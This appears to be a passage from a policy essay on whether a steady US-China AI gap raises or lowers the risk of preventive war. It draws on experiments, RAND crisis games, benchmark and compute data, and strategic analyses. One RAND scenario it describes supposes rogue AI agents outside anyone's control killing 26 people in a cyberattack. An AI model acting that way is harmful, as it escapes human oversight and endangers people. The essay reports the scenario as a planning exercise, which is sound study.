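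The word "democracy" may also have changed beliefs that the experiment was meant to keep fixed. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argued that it leads Americans to assume that a country is mostly white, and that this assumption explains their reluctance to attack. Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed the data in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* and disagreed. Respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country, and none of the hundreds of open-ended descriptions of the country mentioned skin colour. An experiment on plateaus would have a similar problem, because respondents may assume that a rising country is hostile and a stagnant one harmless.

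### Larger and smaller power shifts

A few experiments vary the size of a power shift. In *Rising Power on the Mind* (Tingley 2017), 1,372 Americans read about an island divided between the United States and a country that was growing stronger. That country proposed to take a small part of the American territory, and rejecting the proposal meant conflict. Respondents were significantly more likely to reject it if they had read that the other country would become "much more" powerful rather than only "slightly" more powerful. Their most common reason was that the United States should use its advantage while it had one.

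This difference disappeared when respondents read that both countries would publicly agree to the proposal. Such a promise is worthless in the bargaining models, but many respondents seem to have thought it would hold.

A second group of 1,388 people considered the same dispute, this time with the United States as the country that had grown stronger. Most did not want to take more land, even though they were told that many Americans disliked the existing division. When Tingley left that remark out, support for taking land vanished. The respondents' reluctance conflicts with the models' assumption that a rising state will exploit its new strength. They may have been generous because they were judging their own country, and people seldom see their own country's power as a threat to others.

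Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had students in Nanjing play a game for money that closely follows the two-round model. In each of two stages, a rising player offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens. If the declining player fights, the winner takes all 20 tokens from both stages and each side pays 5. In one version, the declining player's chance of winning drops from 80% to 30% between the stages, so fighting in the first stage is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens, more than the 10 the rising player can offer in that stage. In the other version, the chance drops from 70% to 30%, so fighting in the first stage is worth 9 tokens and a large enough offer should prevent it.

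| | Drop from 80% to 30% | Drop from 70% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the first stage | always fight | never fight |
| Declining players who fought in the first stage | 56.6% | 41.0% |
| Declining players who fought after an offer of all 10 tokens | 46.8% | 25.1% |

The larger shift caused more wars, as the theory predicts, but the difference was far smaller than predicted. A quarter of declining players fought even after being offered 10 tokens, which was worth more than fighting. Removing the preventive motive therefore did not eliminate war in the experiment, although the second version still contained a large shift, and some players may have been reacting to that. When Abbink and colleagues raised the cost of war from 5 tokens to 9, wars almost disappeared as long as the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage.

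Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, kept the power shift the same and varied the economic outlook. Over 21 rounds, one player's relative strength rose from 0.2 to 0.8 while the other's fell from 0.8 to 0.2. In each round, the two players split a sum of money equally unless one challenged. If that happened, they lost a tenth of the money and divided the rest according to strength. Conflict broke out in 73.7% of rounds when the sum shrank over time, 67.8% when it stayed constant and 58.4% when it grew. Selfish, fully rational players would have fought equally often in all three conditions.

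A challenge in this game does not stop the other player's rise, so the players were seizing an opportunity rather than preventing a decline. The result still matters for plateaus because relative power can level off in different ways. The balance of power stays flat both when two rivals each grow by 4% a year and when both stagnate, but the stagnating rivals resemble the students who fought more.

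### A test with a level rival

None of these experiments includes a rival whose relative power will stay the same. Abbink and colleagues could add one by keeping the chance of winning at 80% in both stages for the player who currently declines. Fighting would still be worth 11 tokens, but the other player would now have to offer at least 11 over the two stages to avoid a war in the second. The theory predicts peace, and any fighting would show how much conflict occurs without expected decline.

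A survey could test separately how past and predicted plateaus affect support for an attack. Respondents would read that a rival's relative power had either grown or stayed level for ten years, and that experts expected it to grow, stay level or fall over the next ten. If the models are right, only the forecast should affect support. If people judge a rival by its record, ten level years would reassure them even when experts expected the rival to grow. Another version could describe a rival whose power is level but who has a 20% chance of a sudden breakthrough. The survey should also ask what respondents think the rival wants, to check whether the forecast changed their view of its intentions. It would need about 1,500 respondents per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 45% support for a strike.

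Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, surveyed staff at American foreign policy think tanks as well as the public, which brings the evidence closer to people who advise governments. They varied whether a rising power used its foreign aid and investment to support or challenge the existing order. The country was rising in every version, so this experiment also concerns a rival's intentions rather than a plateau in its power.

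### RAND's exercises on the arrival of AGI

Crisis games involve fewer people than surveys but let them argue, ask questions and explain their advice. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of Day After AGI, a series of games run by RAND. Ten to sixteen participants meet for two hours, usually playing the senior officials of the National Security Council. They receive intelligence about a crisis and recommend a response to the president, then do so again after the situation changes. According to Girven, who works on the series, RAND had held 52 sessions on nine scenarios by the time it published its first results.

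That first publication, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) in *Infinite Potential*, covers six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

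Participants disagreed about how much it would matter if China developed AGI first. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They took more seriously the options that could help American AI development but destabilize relations with China. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left to act, which depended on how they defined AGI.

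"More aggressive" need not mean an attack. Predd and colleagues mention actions to counter China's progress or speed up America's, whereas Burdette and Demelash, also writing for RAND, directly address preventive attack. The organisers also did not assign beliefs at random, so a participant who already favoured confrontation may have adopted the idea of a first-mover advantage to justify it. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that rivals would copy any AGI within weeks and the other half that copying would take years.

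Participants in the series are told to assume that technology and geopolitics are much the same as today, apart from the changes in the scenario. They could therefore agree that the present balance was flat and still give opposite advice. Suppose that in the earlier breakout game, with the same odds of victory, several advisers agree that the chance of a breakout is 30% but disagree about how many later rounds it would affect and whether the state could still stop it after it began. The percentages are thresholds, and attacking today is the better choice when the chance of a breakout is above them.

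| Rounds affected by a breakout | No chance to act later | Even chance of acting in time later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wait (80%) | wait (no chance is high enough) |
| 4 | attack (20%) | wait (36%) |
| 8 | attack (10%) | attack (19%) |

The advisers already accept that the rival has gained nothing for ten years, so evidence of this would help settle the disagreement only if it made them think a breakout is less likely. Evidence that rivals could quickly copy the technology would move an adviser up the table, and better intelligence about the rival's laboratories could move one to the right. Participants in Two Moonshots similarly wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

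### An attack from an unknown source

The second report in the series, by Smith and colleagues, covers four sessions held over two months starting in the spring of 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The number of officials ranged from just one in one session to every participant in another, so differences between sessions could reflect who took part.

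In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. If participants thought China was to blame, they considered the attack an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they thought the AI agents were acting alone, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to contain them. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed participants towards more aggressive options.

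This is the logic of preemption, so a long plateau in rival power would not have eased the participants' fear the way reliable evidence about the source of the attack would have. Participants in all four sessions called for more investment in finding such evidence quickly.

### How often players attack

RAND's participants all advise the American president, so these sessions provide no evidence of how China would respond. In another game, Intelligence Rising, some of the competing teams play governments such as the United States and China. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 of these games over four years, and concludes that AI races are destabilising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, in the game, governments that see themselves falling behind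 sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and that its developers have become more concerned about this over time.

Evidence from crisis games can't support a much more precise estimate of how often governments would attack than "sometimes". Even an exact count of attacks in the games would be a poor guide, because players lose nothing if a war goes badly and the designers choose situations that force hard decisions. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". The games are more useful for learning which beliefs lead people to recommend force and for finding moves that the designers had not considered.

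In Intelligence Rising, the governments that turn to force think they are losing the race, and they would still be behind if the gap held steady.

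## Measurements of the American and Chinese positions in AI

Whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is steady depends on the measure. The Chinese lag in months has shown no clear trend since 2023, but the American lead in computing capacity is much larger. The two countries' models can also grow further apart in capability while the lag in months stays constant.

### The lag in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index. The Chinese lag is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, and every model at the top of the index was American. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model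 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

The lag fluctuates partly because of how it is defined. It grows by a month for every month without a better Chinese model, then drops when one appears. The lag also depends on what American companies are working on. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes how DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, after OpenAI had concentrated for a time on making its models cheaper and faster. By then OpenAI had reopened the gap with o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering.

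Forecasts that the gap was about to close have a poor record. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3.

The next scare came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* noted that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch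 AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Another index, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked it third in the world in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A government that treated the July rankings as a breakout would have been reacting to an ordinary release.

By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the lag could grow to nine months, though part of the difference in scores reflects a recent change in how Artificial Analysis calculates them. A lag of six to nine months is a reasonable summary of current estimates and is close to the average since 2023, so the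 balance is roughly flat on this measure.

### Why the estimates disagree

A lag of six to nine months is an average over very different skills. Kimi K3 led the front-end coding test but solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Some American models solved close to 90%.

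Kimi K3 was also well behind in cyberattack skills, which have a more obvious military use. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government evaluators, tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test, the evaluators asked models to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 could still do harm, since it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

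The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are secret. He told the Hindustan Times, in *China is having another AI moment*, that Chinese laboratories appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. *How far behind are open models*, which sets out the analysis, adds that evaluators may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect secret questions, and that poor hosting can lower the scores and exaggerate the gap.

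Sources also disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. CAISI's results show China losing ground, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, were six to ten months behind on cyber skills through most of 2025 but only four to seven months behind by mid-2026. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the Chinese deficit on LiveBench, a general benchmark, fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in the autumn, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. This is evidence that China is catching up, but it comes from one public benchmark, the kind on which Chinese models tend to do best.

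### Computing capacity

AI companies need computing capacity to train and run models. A country with more of it can run more experiments and more copies of a finished model, so two countries with equally good models could still get very different amounts of work out of them.

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) put its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

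Chip production shows a similar gap. These are Epoch AI's estimates for the leading chip designer in each country:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing capacity of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei is catching up with Nvidia in the number of chips, but each one is much weaker, so the total computing power of its 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Electricity is less of a problem for China. But Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese site with the same power supply would deliver 40% as much computing, according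 to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

Comparing single sites or companies overstates the American advantage, because Chinese companies also import chips, smuggle them and rent computers abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than fifty times what Horinger holds. It expects 8.8 million in 2027, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports, which would be growth of about 90% in a year. The capacity in Epoch AI's worldwide chip-sales data recently grew by 160% in a year. At those rates, China's share of the total would fall by about a quarter in a year.

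The United States is far ahead of China in computing capacity and is probably widening its lead. Chinese leaders have more reason than American ones to worry about this trend.

### What holds the lag steady

China is only about seven months behind the United States despite having much less computing capacity. In *United States vs China*, Heffernan (2026) summarises the Institute for Progress's explanation. The United States has about 16 times as much capacity for training models, which alone should give it a 13-month lead. Chinese laboratories recover about half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and this leaves a lead of 6.5 months.

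A follower that learns mainly by distilling the leader's models will tend to stay a fairly constant distance behind, because it advances when the leader does but cannot copy a model that does not yet exist. Distillation could therefore make the lag plateau without either government intending it. It may also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber results.

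How much Chinese companies rely on distillation is disputed. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale. China has rejected the accusation. The estimate that distillation is worth half the gap comes from an organisation that campaigns for tighter controls.

If the estimate is right, the lag could double because American companies blocked copying, without any change in Chinese talent or chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and that the Commerce Department has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese customers. The Chinese company Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips.

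American export policy could also shrink the gap. Since January 2026 the American government has considered applications to sell China the H200, a more capable chip than any Huawei makes. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so those exports would provide more than three times as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026.

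Adoption has a weaker effect on the lag. *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models in usage on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, and costs roughly a sixth as much as leading American ones. In June, US government restrictions helped it by leading Anthropic to withdraw its best models for several weeks, which gave foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere. Wide use brings in revenue and helps developers find their models' faults. But Chinese companies sell cheaply in a crowded market, and Bloomberg Intelligence says the industry may not be profitable until 2030, so the revenue may not pay for many more chips.

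A plateau that depends on American export rules and Chinese access to American models could end quickly. Anthropic, which would benefit from tighter restrictions on its Chinese competitors, argues that action against smuggling and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Chinese leaders would see the same policy as a shift in power against them, so measures meant to reassure Washington could give China a motive for preventive war that a stable balance would have removed.

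### The arithmetic of a constant lag

A lag in months measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Working out how far the leader has moved since then also requires knowing the pace of progress.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the follower travels the same path L months later, and the length doubles every T months, the leader's tasks are longer by a factor of:

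2^(L / T)

With a lag of 7.2 months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader is two doublings ahead, a fourfold gap. If doubling took 1.8 months, the same lag would put the leader four doublings ahead, a sixteenfold gap. The table also includes the shortest and longest lags that Epoch AI recorded up to the end of 2025.

| Lag | Doubling every 7.2 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
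|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 7.2 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 14 months | 3.8 times | 15 times | about 220 times |

In March 2025 METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, close to the figure in the first column. If China's lag had stayed at 7.2 months throughout, the gap would have grown from twofold to fourfold. To keep the gap twofold, China would have had to halve its lag to 3.6 months.

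Even at a constant pace, the difference in hours grows. Suppose the leader's models can complete 24-hour tasks and the follower's 6-hour tasks. After another 7.2 months, the figures are 96 hours and 24 hours. The ratio is still four, but the difference has grown from 18 hours to 72.

The results differ on other scales. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a lag of 7.2 months is a constant gap of about eight points on that index. The lag can also shrink while the gap in points stays the same. In the first five months of 2026, leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of eight points and four months, according to Epoch AI. The best Chinese model had trailed by nearly nine points in December 2025, which would be more than seven months at 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because the two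 groups of models differ, but it suggests that the frontier had sped up and that the followers had kept pace without getting much closer in points.

The calculation also assumes that the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same speed. For cyberattacks, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports separate estimates by Lyptus Research that task length doubles every 5.7 months and that open models trail by 5.7 months. Because the lag equals one doubling time, the gap in task length is twofold.

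### From benchmarks to power

Nobody has a formula for converting a fourfold gap in task length into a state's odds of winning a war. Some gaps may have no military effect. If both countries' models already plan supply routes well enough, for example, a better planner adds little. A small difference could be decisive elsewhere, such as when only one side's models can break into the other's command networks. Strategic analysis is needed to judge whether an AI lead produces geopolitical power at all.

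Published comparisons also cover only released models. If American companies used their best models internally for three months before releasing them, and Chinese companies released theirs at once, a public lag of seven months would mean an actual lag of ten. If Chinese companies waited three months and American companies released at once, the actual lag would be four. Leaders on each side know more about their own unreleased models than about the other side's, so they could reasonably disagree about the balance.

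The country with the best model may not be the first to put it to military use. Suppose state A is seven months ahead but needs 36 months to get a new model into service, while B needs only 24. B's forces would have the model in service five months before A's. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compare the United States and its partners with China in eight layers of the AI industry. They judge the two sides equal in models. The American side dominates chips, cloud computing and software applications, while China leads in energy and dominates raw materials and connected devices. Even if the lag in models stays constant, military power could shift toward either side once armies start using the technology.

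### What would reveal a breakout

A leader worried about a power shift should watch the rival's total computing capacity, including what it rents abroad. Capacity limits the training of new models and the number of copies a state can run, and it is hard to build in secret. Satellite images showed workers clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation. In August 2026, analysts could see the building that Epoch AI expects to open in February 2028.

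Rented capacity gives much less warning, because a company can sign a contract for computers that already exist. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses rented capacity unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. A single data centre is also a poor guide to the total. Horinger's capacity doubled between May and August 2026 when one more building began operating, but it still accounts for less than 2% of the capacity available to China.

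Testing new models is the natural way to check whether the capacity is producing results. The most useful tests have secret questions and cover skills with military value. Their results should be converted from months into doublings. Testing can be quick; the British and American evaluators published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its release.

A single result is weak evidence of a change, however, because the lag has varied so much. Suppose the lag is seven months today and a leader will believe in a change only when it falls below four months, the lowest value up to 2025. If China began to advance at twice the American pace, the lag would shrink by a month every month and reach four after three months. If China advanced only 20% faster, this would take 15 months. With frequent testing, the leader would therefore detect a fast change within a few months but could miss a slow one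 for more than a year.

A secret breakout is the hardest case. A laboratory might discover a much better training method and run it on computers it already has. No new building would appear, and outsiders would have nothing to test until the laboratory released the model or the state used it. In the earlier breakout calculation, waiting was safer for a state that was likely to see a breakout in time to act. Satellites can give a government some confidence that it would see new data centres in time, but they are little help in detecting a new method.

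## Strategic analyses of attacking a rival's AI development

A government that fears a secret breakout has to decide whether it would attack to stop one. The bargaining models reduce that decision to a few quantities, such as the size of the power shift and the damage a war would do. Nobody can measure these for AGI yet, so strategists estimate them from history, nuclear deterrence, and guesses about what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe.

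### Four variables in the decision to attack

Burdette and Demelash build their framework on four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how effective an attack would be, what it would cost, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. A simple formula, with invented numbers, shows how the four interact. Let L be what a state would lose if its rival gained a large lead in AI, and q the chance of that happening. An attack would avert a share e of the loss and cost C, including retaliation. The two states will fight anyway with probability w. Attacking pays if:

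e × q × L > (1 − w) × C

Only part of the cost of war counts against attacking now, because a state that will have to fight eventually does not avoid that cost by waiting. In the table, L is 50.

| Situation | q | e | C | w | Loss averted | Added cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is gaining | 80% | 50% | 20 | 20% | 20 | 16 | attack |
| Plateau that leaders trust | 0% | 50% | 20 | 20% | 0 | 16 | no attack |
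| Flat record, breakout possible | 30% | 50% | 20 | 20% | 7.5 | 16 | no attack |
| Flat record, breakout possible, war likely anyway | 30% | 50% | 20 | 70% | 7.5 | 6 | attack |
| Flat record, breakout possible, weaker but cheaper attack | 30% | 30% | 5 | 20% | 4.5 | 4 | attack |
| Rival is gaining and can retaliate with nuclear weapons | 80% | 50% | 500 | 20% | 20 | 400 | no attack |

If leaders expect a plateau to last, q is zero and no other term in the formula can justify an attack. A flat record with some chance of a breakout still prevents the attack in the third row, but not when leaders think war is coming anyway or have an option with few drawbacks, such as limited sabotage.

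A plateau can make an attack more or less effective. During years without a crisis, the attacker can study the rival's AI industry, but the rival can also disperse and protect it. An attack's effect also depends on how the follower keeps up. If Chinese laboratories stay seven months behind partly by learning from American models, an attack that stopped American progress would also deprive China of the models it learns from.

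Attacking would be about as dangerous whether the AI gap was widening or steady, since both countries would have nuclear weapons either way. A plateau also doesn't settle the dispute over Taiwan, which is the most likely reason for leaders to think war is coming anyway, but it does give the dispute time to ease. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, finds it odd that people who predict breathtaking technological change also assume that hostility between Washington and Beijing will stay the same.

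### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

This may be because, before anyone has AGI, leaders are unsure whether it will work, whether the rival will get it first, or whether it will matter in war, and each doubt lowers q in the formula. A state that already has AGI knows what it can do and therefore what the state would lose if a rival caught up. The state may also expect AGI to make an attack more effective or retaliation less damaging.

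This finding suggests that a steady gap can still give the leader a motive to attack. If China remains seven months behind until an American company builds AGI, the United States will have a monopoly for about seven months and will know roughly when it ends. If AGI instead let the United States pull further ahead every month, the country could wait, because its position would keep improving. The motive to attack is strongest when the advantage is large but temporary, and a constant lag would make it temporary.

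The United States did not start a preventive war before it lost its atomic monopoly, which gives some reason to expect restraint. But the bombs of that time could not have won a war outright. A government that believed AGI could win one would have a stronger motive to attack than Truman's government had.

Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, infers from the RAND work that if the risk of attack is highest when leaders believe in powerful AI, briefing them thoroughly about it could raise that risk. Keeping them ignorant would do little to help, since they would then learn of the technology's power in the middle of a crisis.

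### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

How much a state would lose by coming second in the race to AGI depends largely on whether AGI would let the winner escape nuclear retaliation. Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied the basic bargaining model, argues in Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not make this possible.

Fearon's argument rests on the view that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so the relative size of their armies and economies no longer decides whether one can conquer the other. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear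 war. The side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger opponent.

To escape this situation, a state with AGI would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. Suppose the enemy has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, there is about a 5% risk that at least one survives. A real attacker could not know these percentages, because nobody can rehearse such an operation at full scale. The defender can also respond with decoys, more secure communications and new means of delivery. Fearon notes that Russia has already developed new nuclear weapons partly in response to American missile defences.

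He does expect AGI to affect conventional war. It could help a state seize marginal territory, but he guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour the defender, because attacking troops have to expose themselves by moving. He also concedes that AGI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed until the other side adapted. He thinks a planned attack in that period is unlikely, and that a more plausible danger is an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

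If Fearon is right, a plateau in AI would remove a motive for preventive war that was already weak. Powell's condition for war after a single shift in power is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the size of the shift and d is the share of benefits that war destroys. Nuclear retaliation keeps d so high that hardly any shift could justify an attack. AGI would make preventive war between nuclear powers attractive only if it lowered d.

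In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two co-authors object to part of this reasoning. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define an intelligence that people cannot conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and compare people guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's essay already answers this objection. He writes that if any imaginable capability counts as a threat, the only rational policy is to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary, and no government could trust even itself to win the race. The limits he identifies for AGI, such as the impossibility of testing a first strike or predicting an opponent's random choices, would apply to any intelligence and make a confident, premeditated first strike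 very unlikely. They are less reassuring in a crisis, when frightened leaders may not need confidence to attack.

### What leaders would have to believe

Mueller agrees that beliefs about AGI matter more than the truth about it. Writing in Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the AI race will cause a war only if leaders acquire a new motive to use force and deterrence then fails. Most writing on AI and war concentrates on the motive. But states have had motives for war throughout history, and deterrence has usually held, especially between great powers since 1945. Mueller sees no reason why it should work less well in disputes about AI unless leaders come to think that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

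Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, learn what they can through espionage, and then put the technology to use faster. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private American laboratory. A government with either view would have little reason to attack a leader, however steady or large its lead.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons on both sides. They doubt that policymakers would take superintelligence seriously, and they note that an attack might fail to stop a rival's programme and that the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either country might take a similar risk to avoid being at a rival's mercy. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, so a race would increase tension in a place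 the two countries already have reason to fight over.

They also describe a danger that exists even when the balance of power is not shifting. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but cannot reliably measure AI capability. Each side could therefore enter a confrontation expecting to win, particularly if one had secretly compromised the other's systems. This is the problem of private information in Fearon's $100 example.

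Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has little control over such exaggeration. AI companies attract investment by promising revolutionary technology, and foreign governments hear the same promises. So a rival could grow more frightened during a plateau simply because the companies' forecasts became bolder.

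### The danger of a long approach to AGI

Sarah Kreps challenges the idea that a plateau is safe. In her chapter of the work by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when everyone expects transformative AI but nobody can tell how close a rival is. Governments cannot see a rival's code or data the way they can see its missiles. When they cannot tell whether a new capability is defensive, they tend to assume the worst, arm in response, and worry that waiting will leave them facing a stronger enemy. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises.

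She therefore prefers a faster and more transparent race. She assumes the main governments could observe test results, computing capacity and similar signals, even if the models stayed secret. She thinks AGI, once it existed, could help leaders predict how others would react to their moves.

Her argument depends partly on how long the ambiguous period lasts. Suppose each year of it carries a 1% risk that a government attacks because it has misjudged its rival.

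| | Risk per year | Length | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow approach | 1% | 20 years | 18% |
| Slower approach | 1% | 30 years | 26% |
| Fast approach, same yearly risk | 1% | 5 years | 5% |
| Fast approach, triple the yearly risk | 3% | 5 years | 14% |
| Fast approach, five times the yearly risk | 5% | 5 years | 23% |

Hurrying helps in this example unless it raises the yearly risk more than about fourfold. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. The pace of progress METR measured in 2026 makes the later end of that range less likely, and a shorter wait weakens the case for hurrying.

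Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies under competitive pressure already spend less time testing their models before release, and he expects the consequences to grow as the systems become more powerful. He also warns that a state may feel compelled to strike if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. That fear is more likely to arise in a fast race.

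The bargaining models raise a further difficulty for Kreps's remedy of transparency. Transparency prevents wars that start from a mistake, but not those that start from a commitment problem. If China could see that the United States was six months from AGI, it would have a stronger motive to attack. Transparency works best when it would show that neither side is about to win, because secrecy can make a real plateau as frightening as an imminent breakout.

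### Preparing for a Chinese breakthrough

A recent American proposal shows that a lead does not end interest in preventive action. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how the United States might try to keep China from building AGI. Stokes, a former White House official, said at an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include military strikes on Chinese data centres.

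Stokes's exercise is a precaution against a breakout by a state that is now behind, not a prediction that China will win. He finds that AGI is rising on the Chinese government's list of priorities but is not yet the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. He also doubts that building AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to find valuable uses for it that cost less than the alternatives.

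CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases. A steady seven-month gap would give the leading and trailing states different motives in each phase.

| Phase | State that is behind | State that is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both pursue AGI | Expects the leader to get there first | Little reason to attack while the gap holds |
| One is on the cusp | Last chance to prevent a monopoly | Can simply continue |
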